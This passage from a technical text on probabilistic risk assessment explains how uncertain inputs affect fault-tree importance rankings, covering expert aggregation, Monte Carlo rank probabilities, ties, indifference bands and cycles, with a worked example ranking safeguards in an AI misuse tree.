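A wide lognormal distribution has a mean far above its median, so using one rather than the other as the point value can change the order of events. Suppose two failures, V and U, have the same role in a tree, so the more probable one ranks higher on FV. V has a long test record, with a median of 0.003 and an error factor of 3. U is poorly understood, with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 30.

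| Event | Median | Error factor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.003 | 3 | 0.0037 |
| U | 0.001 | 30 | 0.0085 |

V has the higher median, but U has the higher mean. If the analyst draws both values many times, U exceeds V in only 31% of the draws. A point ranking based on means would put U first, which is a rank reversal. If U's median is unchanged, this happens at any error factor above about 15.

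The mean is the right number for some purposes. When the inputs are independent, the analyst can get the mean probability of the accident by entering the mean of each input into the tree. On average, U contributes more than twice as much risk as V, so a developer who wants to reduce expected harm may reasonably work on U first. But two-thirds of U's mean comes from the highest 5% of its distribution, where U is above 0.03. The expert has the least evidence there, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the distribution is lognormal. Percentiles fix a mean only loosely. In the cable-fire example, a lognormal distribution with the given percentiles would have a mean of about 20.7, but the lecture gives 18.6.

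Analysts also have to keep track of whether they have a mean or a median. In risk studies the inputs often come as a mean and an error factor, as in the research-reactor model. The analyst divides the mean by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ to get the median. This divisor is 2.7 at an error factor of 10, so a mean of 0.03 corresponds to a median of 0.011.

Cooke and colleagues advise against asking for a "best guess", because the expert may take it to mean the most likely value, the median or the mean. For a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, a best guess of 0.01 implies a median of 0.07 if the expert meant the most likely value, and 0.004 if the expert meant the mean. The two medians differ by a factor of 19, more than the ratio needed for 90% confidence in the order of two single events.

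### Identical components

Uncertain inputs may also depend on each other. Apostolakis and Kaplan (1981) is the usual reference for identical components. If a plant has two valves of the same design and the analyst estimates both failure probabilities from the same records, any error in the estimate applies to both valves. The analyst should draw one value and use it for both. This dependence, called state-of-knowledge correlation, concerns only what the analyst knows. Given the true failure probability, the valves may still fail independently.

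Suppose an accident requires both valves to fail, and their shared failure probability *p* has an error factor of 10. The probability of a double failure is *p*². Its mean is about 7 times the square of the mean of *p*, because a high draw of *p* makes both valves unreliable at once. An analyst who draws a separate probability for each valve therefore underestimates the mean by a factor of about 7, or about 70 if the error factor is 30. The underestimate can also cause software to drop the pair, since programs often discard cut sets whose probability falls below a cut-off.

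The double failure has the same median with separate or shared draws, but its error factor is 26 with separate draws and 100 with a shared draw. If its median is three times that of a competing single event with an error factor of 10, the probability that the double failure ranks higher is 67% with separate draws and 64% with a shared draw.

Sharing a draw can also make a ranking more certain. If the two valves are in different cut sets, the shared probability cancels out of the FV comparison, which then depends only on the other members of each set. For two identical valves behind the same AND gate, a shared draw gives a tie on RAW every time. Separate draws would rank each valve first in half the samples, and a reader might conclude that it is very uncertain which valve matters more.

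The research-reactor model accounts for state-of-knowledge correlation by having identical components share a parameter, so its 44 basic events use 31 parameters. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, covers this correlation in guidance written to complement the NRC's report on uncertainty.

### A bias shared by one expert's answers

The same reasoning can apply when one person estimates the probabilities of different failures. An expert who is generally pessimistic about safeguards may overestimate every failure probability, and these errors tend to partly cancel when the failures are compared.

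For two single events with the same σ, the variance of the logarithm of their ratio is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two errors on the logarithmic scale. If one median is three times the other, both error factors are 10 and the errors are independent, there is a 71% probability that the medians are in the right order. With a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 89%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the order would be certain regardless of how large the errors were.

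The gain is smaller when the two sides of a comparison have different numbers of factors. When R × M is compared with W, a bias shared by all three enters the product twice but W only once, so one instance remains after cancelling. Full correlation therefore gives 78% instead of 67%, still far from certainty. The gain also depends on who estimated which probabilities.

| Inputs whose errors are fully shared | Variance of the log ratio | Probability that R ranks above W on FV |
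|---|---|---|
| None | 3σ² | 67% |
| R and M only | 5σ² | 64% |
| R and W only | σ² | 78% |
| R, M and W | σ² | 78% |

If a specialist in model behaviour estimates R and M while a security specialist estimates W, a bias common to R and M makes the ranking less certain. When the cut sets differ more in their number of uncertain factors, even a bias shared by all the estimates can make the ranking less certain. For example, if one cut set has four uncertain factors and the other has one, and all five have the same error factor, the variance is 9σ² with fully correlated errors and 5σ² with independent errors.

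In Cooke's panels, the errors of different experts on the same questions had a mean correlation of 0.39, while errors on different questions, compared across experts, had a mean correlation of only 0.06. An expert who was too high on one question, relative to colleagues, was therefore barely more likely to be too high on another. Cooke and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wilson and Farrow, who found very few experts with large error correlations between questions. At a correlation of 0.06, confidence in the order of the two single events would be 72%, hardly more than with independent errors.

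These figures weaken the case for assuming 0.8 but do not rule it out. Calibration questions in one panel may cover quite different quantities, so an optimist about safety need not be high or low on all of them, whereas the same optimist would tend to give low values for all safeguard failure probabilities. A bias that affects every expert and every question equally also would not show up in a correlation, which only measures variation around the averages.

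Guarro describes what may be a bias of that kind in space launches. Engineers took component failure rates from handbooks and multiplied them by factors for the stress of a launch. The predicted failure probabilities for whole vehicles were systematically too low, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Some practitioners now start with a failure probability per mission based on the record of complete launches, for example between 0.01 and 0.10, and divide it among the subsystems using estimated ratios. That corrects the overall level, but the ranking of the subsystems then depends on those ratios.

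An analyst without calibration data for the experts should therefore calculate the pairwise probability twice, once assuming independent errors and once assuming a strong shared bias. In the example with two single events, this probability would be between 71% and 89%.

### Combining several experts

When several experts estimate the same inputs, many analysts average their answers, and the method of averaging makes a large difference. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the true number was 200. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' whole distributions instead, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from averaging distributions with equal weights.

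Averaging experts' percentiles produces ranges that are too narrow. Suppose one expert's 90% range for a failure probability is 0.0001 to 0.001 and another's is 0.01 to 0.1. Averaging the endpoints on a logarithmic scale gives 0.001 to 0.01, a range both experts considered unlikely. Averaging the two distributions would keep both possibilities. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that distributions from averaged percentiles failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

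Averaging experts' distributions can lose information about ranks, even when the average is correct. Suppose two experts agree that event *i* is three times as probable as event *j*, but their estimates of both probabilities differ by a factor of 100. One gives medians of 0.03 and 0.01, the other 0.0003 and 0.0001, and both use an error factor of 2. Under each expert's distributions, *i* ranks above *j* with a probability of 97%. If the analyst averages the two experts' distributions for each event and then draws *i* and *j* independently, that probability falls to 73%, because in a quarter of the draws *i* comes from the expert with low values and *j* from the expert with high ones, a combination that matches neither expert's estimates.

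The analyst can avoid this by choosing an expert at random for each draw and sampling every input from that expert's distributions. The resulting pairwise probability is the average of the experts' own pairwise probabilities, which here is 97%. Reporting the experts' rankings separately also helps, because an average of 50% could mean either that neither expert can tell which event is more important or that each is nearly certain and they disagree. More test data might settle the first case, but in the second the experts should first explain their reasons to each other.

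Producing a separate ranking for each expert requires every expert to estimate every input. If different specialists cover different safeguards, nobody has a complete ranking, and differences in how cautious the specialists are directly affect the comparison between safeguards. Shared calibration questions can help by showing which specialists tend to give ranges that are too narrow.

Enlarging a panel reduces error less than one might hope, because experts tend to err in the same direction. If the correlation of 0.39 between experts held for errors on the logarithmic scale, averaging the logarithms of ten experts' medians would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only a third, compared with two-thirds if the experts were independent.

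Analysts can also give more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues weight each expert by accuracy and informativeness, which is higher for narrower distributions. They compared this method with equal weights on questions not used to set the weights, using a score that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. Their method scored higher in 42 of 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower distributions, and average accuracy was slightly lower (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights). Narrower distributions produce more confident rankings, so some loss of accuracy could matter more for a ranking than it does in the combined score.

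Researchers disagree about how well calibration questions identify good experts. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that differences between experts were smaller than both differences between questions and chance variation in the true values. They concluded that screening experts this way may have limited benefit. Lin's earlier work with Bier had supported weighting experts unequally. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times to remove any lasting differences between them. In 20 of 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. They estimated that chance could still explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

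## Sampling importance values and computing rank probabilities

The lognormal formula gives the FV order of R and W, but it cannot handle a sum such as R × M + W, and it compares only one pair at a time. Monte Carlo sampling repeats the importance calculation with many sets of randomly drawn probabilities. It works for any tree, distribution and importance measure, and one run compares every pair of events.

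### The procedure

Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one value for every uncertain input. Events that share a parameter get the same value.
2. Calculate the top-event probability and every event's importance from that one set of values.
3. Rank the events by importance and mark any ties.
4. Store the drawn values, importance values and ranks together in one row.

The analyst repeats these steps, usually thousands of times, and then counts how often each order occurred.

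In some programs, the first step can go wrong if the analyst chooses the wrong setting. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, notes that RiskSpectrum, a program for nuclear risk studies, can sample by event or by parameter. Sampling by event ignores state-of-knowledge correlation, so two identical valves would get different failure probabilities in the same round.

Software may also stop before the last two steps. SAPHIRE is a risk analysis program that Idaho National Laboratory develops for the NRC. Smith, Wood and colleagues (2016) write in *Overview of the SAPHIRE Probabilistic Risk Analysis Software* that version 8 can sample the basic-event probabilities and report the mean, standard deviation and percentiles of each importance measure. Because these figures describe one event at a time, computing how often one event outranks another requires the stored rows.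 For the research-reactor model, Borgonovo took the cut sets from SAPHIRE and wrote separate code to do the sampling.

### Five draws from the misuse tree

The table gives five invented draws. G has an FV of 1 in every draw, so the FV columns omit it.

| Draw | R | M | W | G | FV of R and M | FV of W | RAW order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | W, R, M, G |
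| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.80 | W, R, G, M |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | W, M, R, G |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | W, M, G, R |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.20 | W, R, G, M |

In draw 2, R × M is 0.0002 and W is 0.0008, so the stolen-weights route accounts for 80% of the risk and W outranks R and M on FV. W also outranks them in draw 4. R and M rank above W in the other three of the five draws, so the estimated probability that they outrank W is 60%.

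W ranks first on RAW in every draw, as its structural order over R and M would suggest. R ranks second in three draws, third in one and last in one. It ranks above M in three draws and above G in four. Only draw 1 gives the same full RAW order as the point ranking.

### What the stored rows provide

The simplest output is the distribution of each importance value. With an error factor of 10 on every input, the FV of R has a median of 0.75, the same as its point value, a mean of about 0.65, and a 90% range from 0.05 to 0.99. This distribution is useful for comparing importance with a fixed threshold. If events with an FV above 0.05 count as significant, R qualifies in 95% of draws and W in 78%.

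The rank distribution gives the probability that an event takes each place. For FV at an error factor of 10, it follows exactly from the 67% probability that R × M exceeds W:

| Event | First | Second | Joint second | Joint third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 100% | | | | |
| R | | | 67% | 33% | |
| M | | | 67% | 33% | |
| W | | 33% | | | 67% |

W ranks second or last, never third, but a reader would infer from its average rank of 3.35 that it usually comes third or fourth.

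Adding an event's probabilities for ranks 1 through *k* gives the probability that it is in the top *k*. A developer with the budget to work on two failures, for example, can use this sum to see how likely each failure is to belong in the top two.

For comparisons between events, Borgonovo's *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* arranges the pairwise rank probabilities in a matrix. The entry $p_{ij}$ is the share of draws in which event *i*, in the row, is more important than event *j*, in the column. This is the FV matrix for the misuse tree, again at an error factor of 10:

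| | G | R | M | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G** | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | 0 | – | tie | 0.67 |
| **M** | 0 | tie | – | 0.67 |
| **W** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |

Without ties, $p_{ij} = 1 - p_{ji}$, so half the matrix determines the rest. If *i* is above *j* in the point ranking, a value of $p_{ij}$ near 1 confirms that order. A value near 0.5 means the inputs give almost no information about which event is more important, and a value below 0.5 means the pair is a rank reversal. In the matrix above, G's first place is certain, and the order of R and W is somewhat more likely than its reverse.

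The ratio of two events' importance values, calculated in each row, shows how far apart the events are, which a pairwise probability does not. For R and W on FV, the median ratio is 3 and the 90% range is 1/18 to about 160, so choosing the wrong one of these two failures could matter a great deal. If another pair had the same pairwise probability of 0.67 but a ratio that always stayed close to 1, the choice would hardly matter.

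The matrix cannot replace the rank distribution either. Suppose each of the events A, B and C has a probability of 0.5 of outranking each of the others. All six orders might be equally likely, so that B ranks second in a third of the draws. The matrix would be the same if half the draws gave the order A, B, C and the other half gave C, B, A, but B would then always rank second.

### Counting ties

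R and M always tie on FV, so the rule $p_{ij} = 1 - p_{ji}$ fails for them. Both entries are 0 if the program counts only strict inequalities, and 1 if it also counts ties.

The usual fix is to count each tie as half a win for each event. This restores the rule, but it gives a permanent tie the same 0.5 as a pair whose order is completely uncertain. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* plots a RAW matrix for the research reactor in which events behind the same OR gate appear as blocks of grey, the shade for any value between 0.40 and 0.60. A reader who doesn't know the tree can't tell that these events are tied. It is safer to store three counts for each pair (above, tied and below) and mark permanent ties in the matrix.

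Rounding can also break a tie, because multiplying the same factors in a different order can make two equal importance values differ in the last digit. The program will then rank one above the other. Treating values as tied when they differ by less than one part in a billion prevents this, but that tolerance is too small to cover the 1% gaps that appear when software calculates RAW without simplifying the cut sets.

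Ties also affect top-*k* probabilities. On FV, G always takes one of the top two places. W takes the other in 33% of draws, and R and M share it in 67%. If the analyst gives R and M full credit for the shared place, each has a 67% chance of being in the top two, twice W's. If each gets half credit, their chances are 34%, almost the same as W's. Full credit gives the probability that at most one event ranks strictly higher, while half credit makes the probabilities across all events sum to two, the number of places. The table should state which method the analyst used.

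### Drawing importance values separately

Importance values from the same tree depend on the same inputs, so drawing each event's importance independently from its own distribution and comparing the results gives wrong pairwise probabilities.

The FV values of R and W show this. They add up to almost exactly 1, since every accident comes through one route or the other and very few come through both. Separate draws could give R an FV of 0.9 and W an FV of 0.8, which no set of probabilities can produce. They also raise the calculated probability that R ranks above W from 67% to 74%, making the ranking look more certain than it is. The error is worse for R and M, which always tie, because separate draws would put each ahead of the other half the time.

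Using the rank distributions does not avoid the problem. R and M have the same distribution, with a 67% chance of joint second place and a 33% chance of joint third. Treating the two ranks as independent would put R above M in 22% of cases and below it in another 22%.

### Overlapping ranges

For the same reason, overlapping ranges such as those Borgonovo and Smith plotted for the lunar mission do not necessarily mean that the order is uncertain. The ranges of Birnbaum importance in the misuse tree, for example, overlap misleadingly. W's Birnbaum importance is almost equal to G, so its 90% range is about 0.01 to 1. R's is close to G × M and ranges from about 0.0002 to 0.1. The two ranges overlap between 0.01 and 0.1.

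Yet W ranks above R in about 98% of draws. Both values contain G, which cancels in the comparison, so the order changes only if monitoring misses nearly every attempt. If the two values were drawn independently from their ranges, W would rank above R in only about 90% of draws.

If the 5th percentile of one event's importance is above the 95th percentile of another's, the first event ranks higher in at least 90% of draws, regardless of how the two values are related. The order can reverse only when the first value is in its lowest 5% or the second is in its highest 5%. If the 5th-to-95th percentile ranges overlap, the analyst has to compare the two values in each draw.

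### How many draws are enough

A pairwise probability from a finite number of draws has some sampling error. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) defines the Monte Carlo standard error as the standard deviation of an estimate across repetitions of the whole simulation. For a proportion *p* estimated from *N* independent draws, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

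The error is largest at *p* = 0.5, where the order is hardest to determine. With five draws it is about 0.22, so the 60% in the worked example is too imprecise to be of much use. *Utility-based optimization of Fujikawa's basket trial design* (2024), a protocol for comparing clinical trial designs, accepts 1,000 simulated data sets because they keep the standard error of a simulated rate at or below 0.016. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017) calculates that 10,000 repetitions reduce it to 0.005.

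Suppose the true probability is 0.52 and the analyst wants to distinguish it from 0.50. With about 2,400 draws, the difference of 0.02 is roughly two standard errors, but the estimate varies from run to run. In about half of such runs, it would fall below 0.52 and be too close to 0.50 to tell them apart. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 4,900 draws.

| Draws | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Difference from 0.50 detected in 80% of runs |
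|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0044 |

Means and percentiles need far more draws than pairwise probabilities. For a lognormal input with an error factor of 10, Deng calculates that estimating the mean with a 90% confidence interval whose width is 2% of the mean takes about 170,000 draws, and that the same precision for the 95th percentile takes about 237,000. A few very large values dominate the mean of such a distribution, whereas each draw adds at most one to a pairwise count, however extreme it is. Deng also cites an EPRI recommendation of 25,000 draws, which would give pairwise probabilities a standard error of no more than 0.003.

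Large models need extra care because they have many pairs of events to compare. The 44 events of the research-reactor model form 946 pairs. If none of these pairs had a structural order, two or three estimates would be off by more than three standard errors by chance. An analyst who searches the whole matrix for values just below 0.5 will probably find some that are below 0.5 only because of sampling error.

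The formula also fails when the order never changes in the sample, because it then gives a standard error of zero. If *i* ranks above *j* in all 1,000 draws, the probability of the opposite order could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Algebra can often prove that an order is structural, but sampling cannot, however many draws are taken.

If the first run is too small, the analyst can add draws. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* advises recording the final state of the random-number generator so that the new draws continue the sequence instead of repeating it. Stopping as soon as a pair's estimated rank probability crosses 0.5 would bias the result, so it is better to decide the total number of draws in advance.

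### Quasi-random and other sampling schemes

Simple Monte Carlo draws points at random, which leaves gaps and clusters. The NRC's technical reference for SAPHIRE 8 describes an alternative, Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into equally probable slices and draws once from each. Quasi-random sequences also spread the points evenly over all the inputs together.

For well-behaved functions of *d* inputs, the error of a quasi-random estimate shrinks roughly as $(\log N)^d/N$, according to *On the error rate of conditional quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous functions* (2017). That is much faster than the $1/\sqrt{N}$ of random draws. A pairwise comparison is not well behaved in this sense, however, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where two events change places. He (2017), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the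 boundary*, proves that for functions with such jumps the expected error of randomised quasi-random sampling shrinks roughly as

$$N^{-\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{4d-2}}$$

With three inputs, as in the FV comparison of R and W, the exponent is −0.6. With the reactor model's 31 parameters, it is −0.508, almost the same as for random draws. The practical gain may be larger when only a few parameters affect a comparison. The gain can also shrink as the sample grows. In one test in *Quasi-Monte Carlo methods applied to tau-leaping in stochastic biological systems* (2018), the error for test functions with added jumps fell as fast as for smooth functions at small sample sizes, but only as fast as with random sampling at larger ones.

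Quasi-random points are not independent, so the standard error formula does not apply to them. To estimate the error, the analyst can randomise the sequence several times and measure how much the results differ. Borgonovo used one set of 4,096 quasi-random points for the reactor and counted a pair with an estimated probability of 0.49 as a reversal. With independent draws, the standard error would be 0.008, which is too large to distinguish 0.49 from 0.50. Repeated randomised runs would show whether the quasi-random estimate was any more precise.

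The analyst can also calculate part of the comparison exactly. For R and W, this means drawing only R and M, then using W's distribution to calculate the probability that W is below R × M. Each draw contributes a number between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. This smooths out the jump, and in the example it gives the same precision with fewer than half as many draws. *On the error rate of conditional quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous functions* studies this method with quasi-random points and finds an error close to $1/N$ for some typical problems in option pricing.

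The method also works for comparisons where the lognormal formula does not apply. To compare G and W on RAW, the analyst draws R, M and W and calculates the probability that G exceeds R × M + W. At an error factor of 10, W ranks above G with a probability of about 95%.

### Sampling error and input uncertainty

More draws make the estimate of a pairwise probability more precise but don't move it towards 0 or 1. With a million draws, the estimated probability that R ranks above W on FV would be 0.675, with a standard error of 0.0005. There would still be about one chance in three that W is the more important event, because the developer is uncertain about refusals, monitoring and weight security. Staged attacks and security audits can reduce this uncertainty.

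A result given as "67% ± 1%" is easy to misread, because the 1% covers only the sampling error. It would be just as small if the experts' error factors were badly wrong. To see how much the assumed distributions matter, the analyst has to change them and repeat the sampling, and should use the same random numbers in both runs. For a lognormal input, this means storing the standard normal value *z* behind each draw and calculating the probability as the median times $e^{\sigma z}$. Changing the error factor from 10 to 3 then changes only σ, so much of the sampling error cancels when the analyst compares the two runs.

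## Turning rank probabilities into an order or into groups

A matrix of pairwise rank probabilities is hard to act on. The matrix for the 44 events of the research-reactor model holds 946 comparisons, but the people who decide what to inspect or repair need a ranked list or a few groups of similar priority. To produce either, the analyst has to decide how high a pairwise probability must be before one event counts as more important than another, and what to do if the comparisons do not fit into a single order.

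### Percentiles and direct comparison

Baraldi, Zio and Compare start with two components whose importance values are uncertain. A's is uniform between 0.0141 and 0.0155, and B's is uniform between 0.002 and 0.0178. A has the higher mean (0.0148 versus 0.0099), but B has the higher 95th percentile (0.017 versus 0.015), so a cautious analyst who ranked by the 95th percentile would put B first.

Comparing the two values directly instead ranks A first, since A is more important with probability 0.81. B's 95th percentile is high only because its range is wide, and most of that range lies below A's. The percentile ranking also depends on the arbitrary choice of percentile, since A would come first at any percentile below the 84th.

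The figure of 0.81 assumes that the two importance values vary independently, which is acceptable in a demonstration but not for events in the same tree.

### Sorting with an indifference band

The simplest rule ranks one event above another whenever the pairwise probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7. Baraldi, Zio and Compare point out that an estimate may be so close to the threshold that sampling error determines the order, and that three events with probabilities near the threshold may form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

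They therefore use an indifference band, such as 0.3 to 0.7 or 0.4 to 0.6. Two events whose pairwise probability falls inside the band count as equally important, and cost, time or public opinion can decide which to deal with first. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the events by their importance at the mean reliabilities.
2. Take the first event on the list as the pivot, and find the probability that it is more important than each of the others.
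3. Put an event below the pivot if this probability is above the band, above the pivot if it is below the band, and level with the pivot if it is inside the band.
4. Repeat the process separately for the events above and below the pivot until there is nothing left to sort.

This method adapts Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, and avoids calculating every pairwise probability. The saving matters little if the analyst has stored the rows from a sampling run, because comparing all 946 reactor pairs in 10,000 draws takes fewer than ten million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

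In the misuse tree, with error factors of 10, R ranks above W on FV with a probability of 67%. A band of 0.3 to 0.7 gives two groups, with G first and R, M and W together second. A band of 0.4 to 0.6 gives three groups, because it places R and M above W. More data could separate R from W, but not R from M, because their tie is structural.

### What a tie can conceal

Baraldi, Zio and Compare test their rule on a system that needs component C and at least one of components A and B to work. With point values for the failure rates, A has a Birnbaum importance of 0.0149 and B has 0.0099. When the failure rates have lognormal distributions instead, A ranks above B with a probability of 0.49997, and they conclude that A and B are equally important.

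As with R and M, the more reliable component ranks first on Birnbaum importance, so the order of A and B depends only on which failure rate is lower. B has the higher mean failure rate, at 0.0000149 per unit of time compared with 0.00001 for A. The point ranking used these means, but the pairwise probability depends on the medians. B's distribution is wider than A's, and both medians are about 0.0000061, so the two components tie.

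Averaged over the uncertainty, A's Birnbaum importance is still 1.5 times B's, because A matters most when B is unreliable, and B is more likely than A to be very unreliable. The tie means that the two orders are equally likely, but wrongly ranking one component first could still do more harm than wrongly ranking the other first.

Their larger system has six components. It needs D, at least two of A, B and C, and at least one of E and F. D ranks first in every comparison. These are the closest of the other pairs:

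| Comparison | Birnbaum importance at point values | Pairwise probability |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.056 and 0.048 | 0.812 |
| A above C | 0.056 and 0.040 | 0.768 |
| C above B | 0.040 and 0.048 | 0.512 |
| E above F | 0.015 and 0.009 | 0.712 |

With a band of 0.3 to 0.7, the final order is D, then A, then B and C tied, then E, then F. The point ranking put B above C, again because it used means. C's mean failure rate is a third higher than B's, but their medians are almost the same. The size of the gap at point values is also a poor guide to how certain the order is. A is further ahead of C than of B, but its lead over C is less certain because C's failure rate has a much wider distribution than B's. E and F narrowly avoid a tie, and a band of 0.25 to 0.75 would have tied them.

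### Ties that do not carry over

If a tie means that a rank probability falls within a band, two events can both tie with another event but not with each other. Suppose three events play the same role in a tree, each has twice the median probability of the next, and all have independent error factors of 10. The probability that the first ranks above the second is 64%, and it is the same for the second and third, so both pairs are ties in a band of 30% to 70%. The probability that the first ranks above the third is 76%, so that pair is not a tie.

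The groups then depend on which event is the pivot. If the first event is the pivot, the second joins it and the third goes below, but if the second is the pivot, all three are tied. Baraldi, Zio and Compare treat three events as equally important when they find this pattern. Extending that rule to a chain of ten such events, each tied with its neighbours, would make all ten equally important, even though the first would have 512 times the median probability of the last and would rank above it in more than 99.9% of draws.

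It is safer to form groups only from events that are all tied with each other, and to let the groups overlap. In the example with three events, the first and second would form one group and the second and third another. Overlapping groups are less tidy than a numbered list, but they preserve the clear difference between the first and third events.

Some decisions, such as which components receive extra testing, need groups with fixed boundaries. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* uses one threshold for FV and another for RAW, which together define four groups, and calculates the probability that an event belongs to each. An analyst can assign the event to its most probable group or compare its mean FV and mean RAW with the thresholds. The two methods can disagree. For example, if the FV threshold is 0.05 and an event has an FV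 of 0.01 in 80% of draws and 0.5 in the other 20%, its mean FV is about 0.11, which is above the threshold even though its FV is below the threshold in most draws.

### An exceedance measure built from rank distributions

Baraldi, Zio and Compare contrast their method with one they attribute to a 2006 textbook by Modarres. It starts from each event's rank distribution instead of comparing importance values within each draw. If $p_i(a)$ is the probability that event *i* takes place *a*, and first place is number 1, the measure is

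$$r^*_{ij} = \sum_{a=1}^{n} p_i(a) \sum_{b=a}^{n} p_j(b)$$

For B and C in the six-component system, it gives a probability of 0.665 that C ranks above B and 0.649 that B ranks above C. At least one of these must be wrong, because they add up to 1.314 and the probabilities of opposite outcomes cannot exceed 1 in total.

The excess comes from the inner sum, which starts at *b* = *a* and therefore includes cases where both events take the same place. Each of the two figures counts these cases in full, so

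$$r^*_{ij} + r^*_{ji} = 1 + \sum_{a=1}^{n} p_i(a)\,p_j(a)$$

The last term is 0.314 for B and C. In a real draw, B and C share a place only if their importance values are equal. The formula produces shared places because it multiplies the two rank distributions as if the ranks were independent. Splitting the 0.314 equally between the two orders reduces the figure for C above B to 0.508, close to the 0.512 from direct comparison. The apparent two-to-one preference for C therefore came almost entirely from counting the shared places twice.

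With a band of 0.3 to 0.7, both methods leave B and C tied. With a band of 0.4 to 0.6, the rank-based measure puts whichever of the two is the pivot above the other, since 0.649 (B as pivot) and 0.665 (C as pivot) are both outside the band.

Baraldi, Zio and Compare also object that a rank-based measure discards the numerical differences between importance values, but so does their own measure, which counts only which of the two values is larger. Their better argument is that an event's rank depends on every other component in the system, so adding an unrelated component could change the measured preference between B and C.

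### Cycles

Pairwise probabilities can be exactly right and still not be consistent with any order. Suppose three experts estimate the probabilities of failures X, Y and Z. The failures play the same role in a tree, so the most probable one ranks highest on FV. Each expert is confident, but they disagree. For each draw, the analyst picks one expert at random, giving more weight to those who did better on calibration questions.

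| Expert | Share of draws | Order |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | X, Y, Z |
| Second | 35% | Y, Z, X |
| Third | 25% | Z, X, Y |

X ranks above Y in 65% of draws, those from the first and third experts. Y ranks above Z in 75%, and Z ranks above X in 60%. Any order the analyst chooses will therefore place at least one pair the opposite way from most draws.

A cycle can arise without disagreement between experts, and even when the quantities are independent. Butler (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, traces the paradox to a 1959 proof by Steinhaus and Trybuła that three independent random variables can form a cycle. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) gives an example with four dice, whose faces are 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 on the first, six 3s on the second, 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 on the third and 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 on the fourth. Each die beats the next with probability two-thirds, and the fourth beats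 the first with the same probability.

Many simple fault trees cannot produce cycles on FV. If each event belongs to only one cut set and the inputs are independent and lognormal, the event that ranks higher in most draws is the one whose cut set has the larger median product. Sorting the events by these medians therefore gives an order without cycles. Cycles become possible when distributions are skewed on the logarithmic scale, or have several peaks because experts disagree.

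A wide enough indifference band also prevents cycles of three events, the shortest possible. In any one draw, at most two of the statements "X is above Y", "Y is above Z" and "Z is above X" can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2 and the smallest is at most two-thirds. A band of 0.3 to 0.7 therefore rules out these cycles, but a band of 0.4 to 0.6 does not. In a cycle of four events, the smallest probability can be as high as three-quarters, so even the wider band can allow one.

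### Expected rank and majority orders

If the decision-maker insists on a single list, the analyst can order the events by expected rank, their average place over all the draws. Without ties, the matrix is enough to calculate it:

$$E[\text{rank}_i] = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}$$

In the example with three experts, the expected ranks are 1.90 for Y, 1.95 for X and 2.15 for Z. Sorting by expected rank always gives an order, apart from exact ties, but here it puts Y above X even though X ranks above Y in 65% of draws. This happens because Y ranks above Z more often than X does, so the order of X and Y depends on a third event.

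The same difficulty arises in elections, where ordering candidates by average place is called the Borda count. *Aggregation of importance measures for decision making in reliability engineering* (Compare, Bellora and Zio, 2017) applies this and other voting methods to importance rankings. One of its requirements is the Condorcet criterion, under which a candidate that beats every other by majority must come first. X, Y and Z have no such winner, since each loses to one of the others.

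Kemeny's method chooses the order that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs. If each draw is a voter, the method chooses X, Y, Z, which disagrees with each draw on an average of 1.20 pairs. No order has a lower average, and the order by expected rank has an average of 1.50. The method breaks the cycle by overriding its smallest majority, the 60% of draws that rank Z above X.

Finding Kemeny's order becomes impractical when there are many events. Compare and colleagues therefore minimise the total number of places the events move, which is much easier to compute and gives at most twice as many disagreements as Kemeny's order. They also describe a repair step called local Kemenization, which builds a new list by taking events in turn from an existing one. Each event is added at the bottom and moves up past its neighbour for as long as a majority ranks it higher. With the starting list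 Y, X, Z, this step moves X above Y and leaves Z last, which gives Kemeny's order. With Y, Z, X, nothing moves because a majority supports each neighbouring pair. The result can therefore depend on the starting list when the majority preferences form a cycle.

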